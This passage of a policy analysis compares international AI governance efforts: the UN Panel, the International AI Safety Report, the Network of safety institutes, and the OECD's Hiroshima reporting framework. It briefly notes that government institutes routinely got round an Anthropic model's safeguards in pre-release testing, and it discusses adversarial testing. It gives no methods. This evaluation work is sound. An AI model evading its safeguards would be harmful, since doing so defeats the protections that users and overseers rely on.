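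The main argument for the UN Panel is political. Guterres said it would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. The Report's advisers come from 29 countries, nearly all of which were at Bletchley. The UN Panel has members of 37 nationalities, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. It presents its findings to every UN member state. The preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

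The UN also argues that the UN Panel fills a gap. Its FAQ contrasts the UN Panel's continuing assessments with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That phrase does not describe the Report well, since Bengio's team has published at least one version every year since 2024. The Report lacks a permanent home, but the UN Panel has a three-year mandate, so its future is not assured either.

The arguments for a smaller process are speed and independence. Bengio's team published its interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit. The UN took nearly two years to get from the advisory body's proposal to a preliminary report, mostly because governments had to negotiate the mandate and appoint the members. But once the UN Panel existed, it wrote its first report in four months. A small group is quicker to set up, but the UN Panel need not be slower from now on, especially if it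 uses its power to issue briefs between annual reports.

Neither process is clearly more independent. The General Assembly votes on who joins the UN Panel, so politics can affect appointments, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. Bengio has wide control over the Report's text, but one government hosts most of the secretariat.

Ties to companies and donors are a further concern. The UN Panel's members include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure does not remove them. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the UN Panel's independence. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had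 also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a serious problem for a body that presents itself as independent, though they do not show that donors influenced the findings. AI companies also review the Report.

Because Bengio heads both, it is easier to divide the work and less likely that governments will receive contradictory advice. It also makes the two reports less useful as a check on each other. When they agree, as they do on the evidence dilemma, governments should not treat that as independent confirmation.

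### American opposition and Chinese ambitions

In 2026 the US withheld its backing from the Report, voted against the UN Panel's appointment and, at the New Delhi summit, rejected global governance of AI altogether. It attended the Global Dialogue, but at a low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

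The US government prefers coalitions it leads. In June 2026 it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain alliance, where the US and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Continued US membership of the Network fits this pattern. The Network is small, voluntary and technical, and it gives the UN no authority over American companies.

China has supported a UN role since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative backed talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. It is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, and twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

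Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to help countries develop their own AI and narrow the gap with the leaders, which is close to what governments said they wanted before the Global Dialogue. But participants in the July discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and said the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

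The US opposes a UN role in governing AI, while China supports one and is also creating an alternative organisation that it can lead. If the new organisation grows, it could draw attention and money away from the UN as well as from Western-led groups.

These positions date from July 2026, and neither government showed a clear sign of changing its position in the autumn. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the US and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. One suggested that the UN act as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new ones.

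### The Network and the UN

The UN would find it hard to coordinate the Network at present because the two appear to have no formal link. The UN's FAQ does not mention the Network, and the preliminary report includes it only in a list of existing forums. The Report connects the Network and the UN indirectly. The UK institute coordinates the Network and hosts the Report's secretariat, and Bengio leads the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The US, a Network member that opposes the UN Panel, would also have to agree to a formal link.

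The UN system is moving into the Network's field. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, held a workshop on AI testing at a summit in Geneva on 8 July 2026, building on its work on benchmarks. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity for testing AI models. China may now be able to build its own testing network with other countries outside the existing one.

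## The OECD, GPAI and the G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023–2026

The Network's members test AI models themselves, while the G7 asks companies to follow a code of conduct and report publicly on how they do so. G7 leaders began the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. They agreed on the code on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy.

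The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions for developers. These include finding and reducing risks, monitoring for weaknesses after release, reporting publicly on their systems, keeping them secure, helping users recognise AI-generated content and supporting work on technical standards. In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to provide tools for "monitoring the application" of the code. The OECD developed a questionnaire, tested it with 20 organisations that summer and launched it in February 2025.

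### What companies report

The first version had 39 open questions on seven themes, including risk assessment, security, incidents and research, and set no page limit. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 24 reports submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), and lists 10 pages for Anthropic, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Two companies could therefore answer the same question about different things. This is a serious weakness because the framework was meant to make companies' safety measures comparable.

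The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It separates model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). It also covers AI agents. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report a given practice.

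By 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from fewer than 50 organisations, because many of those that reported in 2025 filed again in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years. Amazon and SoftBank filed only in 2025, and Meta is not on the list. Many of the other organisations are far from the frontier of AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

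French organisations filed ten of the 2026 reports, after filing none the year before. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which probably helped with recruitment. More than 50 organisations had promised at the launch to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had filed by the end of November. The French developer Mistral AI was among those that had not.

An organisation can file a report only from a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so the framework leaves out the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

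### What an institute's test could add

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but nobody at the OECD checks whether the answers are true. The OECD may ask for supporting information, which it does not publish. It may also remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its own report, but the rules do not provide for anyone to look for such cases.

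Bogen and colleagues recommended stronger verification, which companies may resist. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 early participants and met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) found that many organisations in the first round reported adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This shows that the practice exists but leaves out what a reader would need to judge whether the safeguards work: which version the testers attacked, how long they tried, how often they succeeded and whether the company fixed what they found.

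Anthropic has both filed reports and opened a model to government testers. Its first report, ten pages long, appeared in April 2025. Five months earlier, the American and British institutes had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that they could routinely get round its safeguards. The report and the test results need not conflict, since a company can test carefully and still release a model that skilled attackers can break. But a description of the company's procedures could not have shown how easily testers would get round the safeguards.

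An institute could not verify a whole report in this way, because its result applies to one version of one model, while most of the first reports described company-wide practices. A test also reveals little about who in the company can stop a release. The OECD could most simply improve the reports by asking developers to link each claim about testing to any outside evaluation of the same model, including unfavourable ones. Readers could then see which claims had some independent support.

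### France's G7 presidency

In a declaration on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers commended the revised framework and promised discussions that would include members of the Network and the OECD, to make different methods of assessing AI risk easier to understand and compare (G7, 2026). This is the clearest link the G7 has drawn between the Hiroshima Process and the Network, but the ministers set no date and promised no specific output.

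At their Evian summit in June, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. If the scheme covered testing, more of the Network's institutes could get access to the most capable models before release.

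In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability council" that would assess models before their release, according to La Presse Canadienne's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested basing it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The council did not yet exist when the ministers met. It would go well beyond both the Hiroshima questionnaire and the Network's work on methods, and would probably need the institutes' staff to do the testing.

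On 9 November France and Canada signed a declaration with Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, ten AI companies and four civil society groups. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) cites the Hiroshima Process as groundwork and recognises that the Network can help make evaluations more comparable and accessible. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the companies that already file Hiroshima reports.

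If its signatories keep to it, the Paris Call could supply much of the evidence missing from the voluntary reports, but its political support is limited. Among the first signatories, only France and Canada were G7 countries, and only those two had their own seats in the Network. The Call remains open to other signatories. The US, which was not a first signatory, takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. It joined the ministers' declaration in May, which took a "pro-innovation approach" to risk, and seems more likely to continue the voluntary reporting than to push for the Paris Call's commitments.

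### GPAI's members and plans

GPAI started in 2020 as a separate partnership of governments and experts, and merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024. OECD countries and GPAI's other members now work together under the GPAI name, with the OECD providing the secretariat. In February 2026 DigitalToday put the membership at 44 countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined that month, according to a statement by the ministers who co-chair GPAI's council (GPAI, 2026).

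Of the Network's ten members, only Kenya appears not to be in GPAI. Seven of the others are OECD countries, Singapore co-chairs GPAI with South Korea, and the EU was a founding member. GPAI also includes Germany, Italy and India, none of which has its own seat in the Network. China is in neither body. The Network could therefore use GPAI to share its guidance with several dozen more governments without admitting new members, but this would do little for Kenya's neighbours or for relations with China.

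Its 2026 workplan leans towards information and advice for policymakers:

- more data on national policies, computing capacity and investment
- wider use of the Hiroshima reporting framework
- analysis of new developments such as AI agents
- more tools in the OECD's online catalogue, and a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons planned in New Delhi
- an AI Policy Toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
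- studies of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

The OECD scheduled the toolkit's first release for 2 June, at an event supported by Costa Rica, Japan and the UK (the OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* gives the programme). None of the listed projects consists of testing models, so the plan fits a division of labour in which GPAI advises on policy and the institutes evaluate models.

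The co-chairs' statement does not mention the Network, although Singapore and South Korea belong to both the Network and GPAI, and Singapore helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests. The omission is weak evidence of rivalry, because the statement is short, mostly lists GPAI's own projects and does not mention the UN Panel either. But the omission does suggest that the two governments saw no joint project worth announcing, even though the Network had been working on evaluation methods that would suit GPAI's catalogue.

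GPAI and the Network are due to have a first working contact on 8 December 2026, when GPAI plans to hold a 90-minute expert workshop on AI assurance at the OECD's conference centre. Assurance means producing and checking evidence that an AI system is safe and fit for its purpose, by methods ranging from testing to certification. Kyungho Song, a senior researcher at Korea AISI, is to speak for the Network. The OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* lists other speakers from the standards bodies ISO and IEEE, Britain's National Physical Laboratory and SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. Government delegates are then to compare their experience and look for ways to cooperate, but the programme does not provide for a joint document.

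### Who should run the Network

The OECD could also have become the Network's host. Before the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, the think tank The Future Society published *Safer together* on the OECD's AI policy site. The post set out three ways to organise a secretariat.

| Secretariat | Main benefits | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates between members | Members share the work and the influence over the agenda | Priorities shift with each host; knowledge gets lost at handovers |
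| Stays in one country | Stable planning; an existing office and contacts | The host may dominate, or appear to, and put off other countries |
| Sits in the OECD or the UN | Wider legitimacy, shared funding, links to countries without institutes | Slow procedures; less attention to frontier risks; harder cooperation with companies |

The UK's role as coordinator for 2026 is closest to the rotation model, since the US was the first chair. The Network has already experienced one drawback of rotation, going about five months in 2025 without settled leadership, though upheaval in Washington and London probably contributed more than the handover did. If the UK stays on, the Network will move towards the second model. The British institute also hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so other governments would have some reason to worry about one country's influence.

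A UN secretariat is hard to imagine while the US opposes a UN role in governing AI. The OECD is a more realistic host because the US is a member and the G7 already relies on it. The OECD has collected reports from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but this is only partial evidence that companies would cooperate, because writing a report about oneself is much easier than giving outsiders access to an unreleased model.

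The Future Society also advised the Network to work with the UN "selectively" to keep its independence and technical focus. The Network could work with the OECD to help monitor the Hiroshima code, track AI incidents and assess risks every year. It might even arrange for members to recognise one another's evaluations, which would spare developers repeated tests of the same model.

Little of this had happened by December 2026. The Network has no apparent formal link to the UN, a more selective approach than The Future Society had in mind. It has no role in checking Hiroshima reports beyond the talks that the G7 ministers promised. Mutual recognition is even further off, because the members are still working out how to make their results comparable. Contacts with the OECD are mainly through individual institutes. For instance, the British institute and the OECD were among the hosts of a panel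 on open-source safety tools in New Delhi in February 2026.

### From testing methods to standards

The institutes, standards bodies and the OECD all give advice on how to show that an AI system is trustworthy. NIST and the Network overlap deliberately on testing methods, as the Network drew heavily on NIST's draft guidelines for its July 2026 guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) overlaps more with the OECD. Its standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify that a company meets them. Under the Hiroshima framework, organisations answer questions about much the same management practices but receive no certification.

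In principle, these could form a sequence. ISO could turn part of the Network's guidance into a requirement, such as the advice to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for testing. An independent auditor could check that a company meets the requirement, and the company could cite the result in its Hiroshima report. The OECD's catalogue could list software for meeting it. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister and one of GPAI's two co-chairs, has described assurance in similar terms, as testing, standards and independent verification.

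Only the step from NIST to the Network has clearly taken place, and the other steps are not happening in order. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework already includes questions for companies about AI agents, but the Network's guidance does not yet cover agents. Companies will therefore describe tests for which governments have no agreed method, so their answers will be hard to compare however well the OECD designs its form. Waiting for a formal standard would be worse, since agents are already in wide use and standards usually take years.

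Countries could use common evaluation methods without adopting the same laws. In the OECD guest post *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), Lee Tiedrich expects that countries may differ on whether to make evaluations mandatory even when the methods are mature. This is a good reason to keep the technical work in one sequence, because a European regulator and an American company could use the same test for different purposes.

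Collections of tools are a clearer case of duplication. The OECD has its catalogue, the New Delhi summit produced the Trusted AI Commons, and the signatories of the Paris Call want a public repository of testing protocols, benchmarks and results. GPAI has at least agreed to contribute to the Commons. A government without an institute will gain little from a third collection unless someone able to test the tools has checked its contents.
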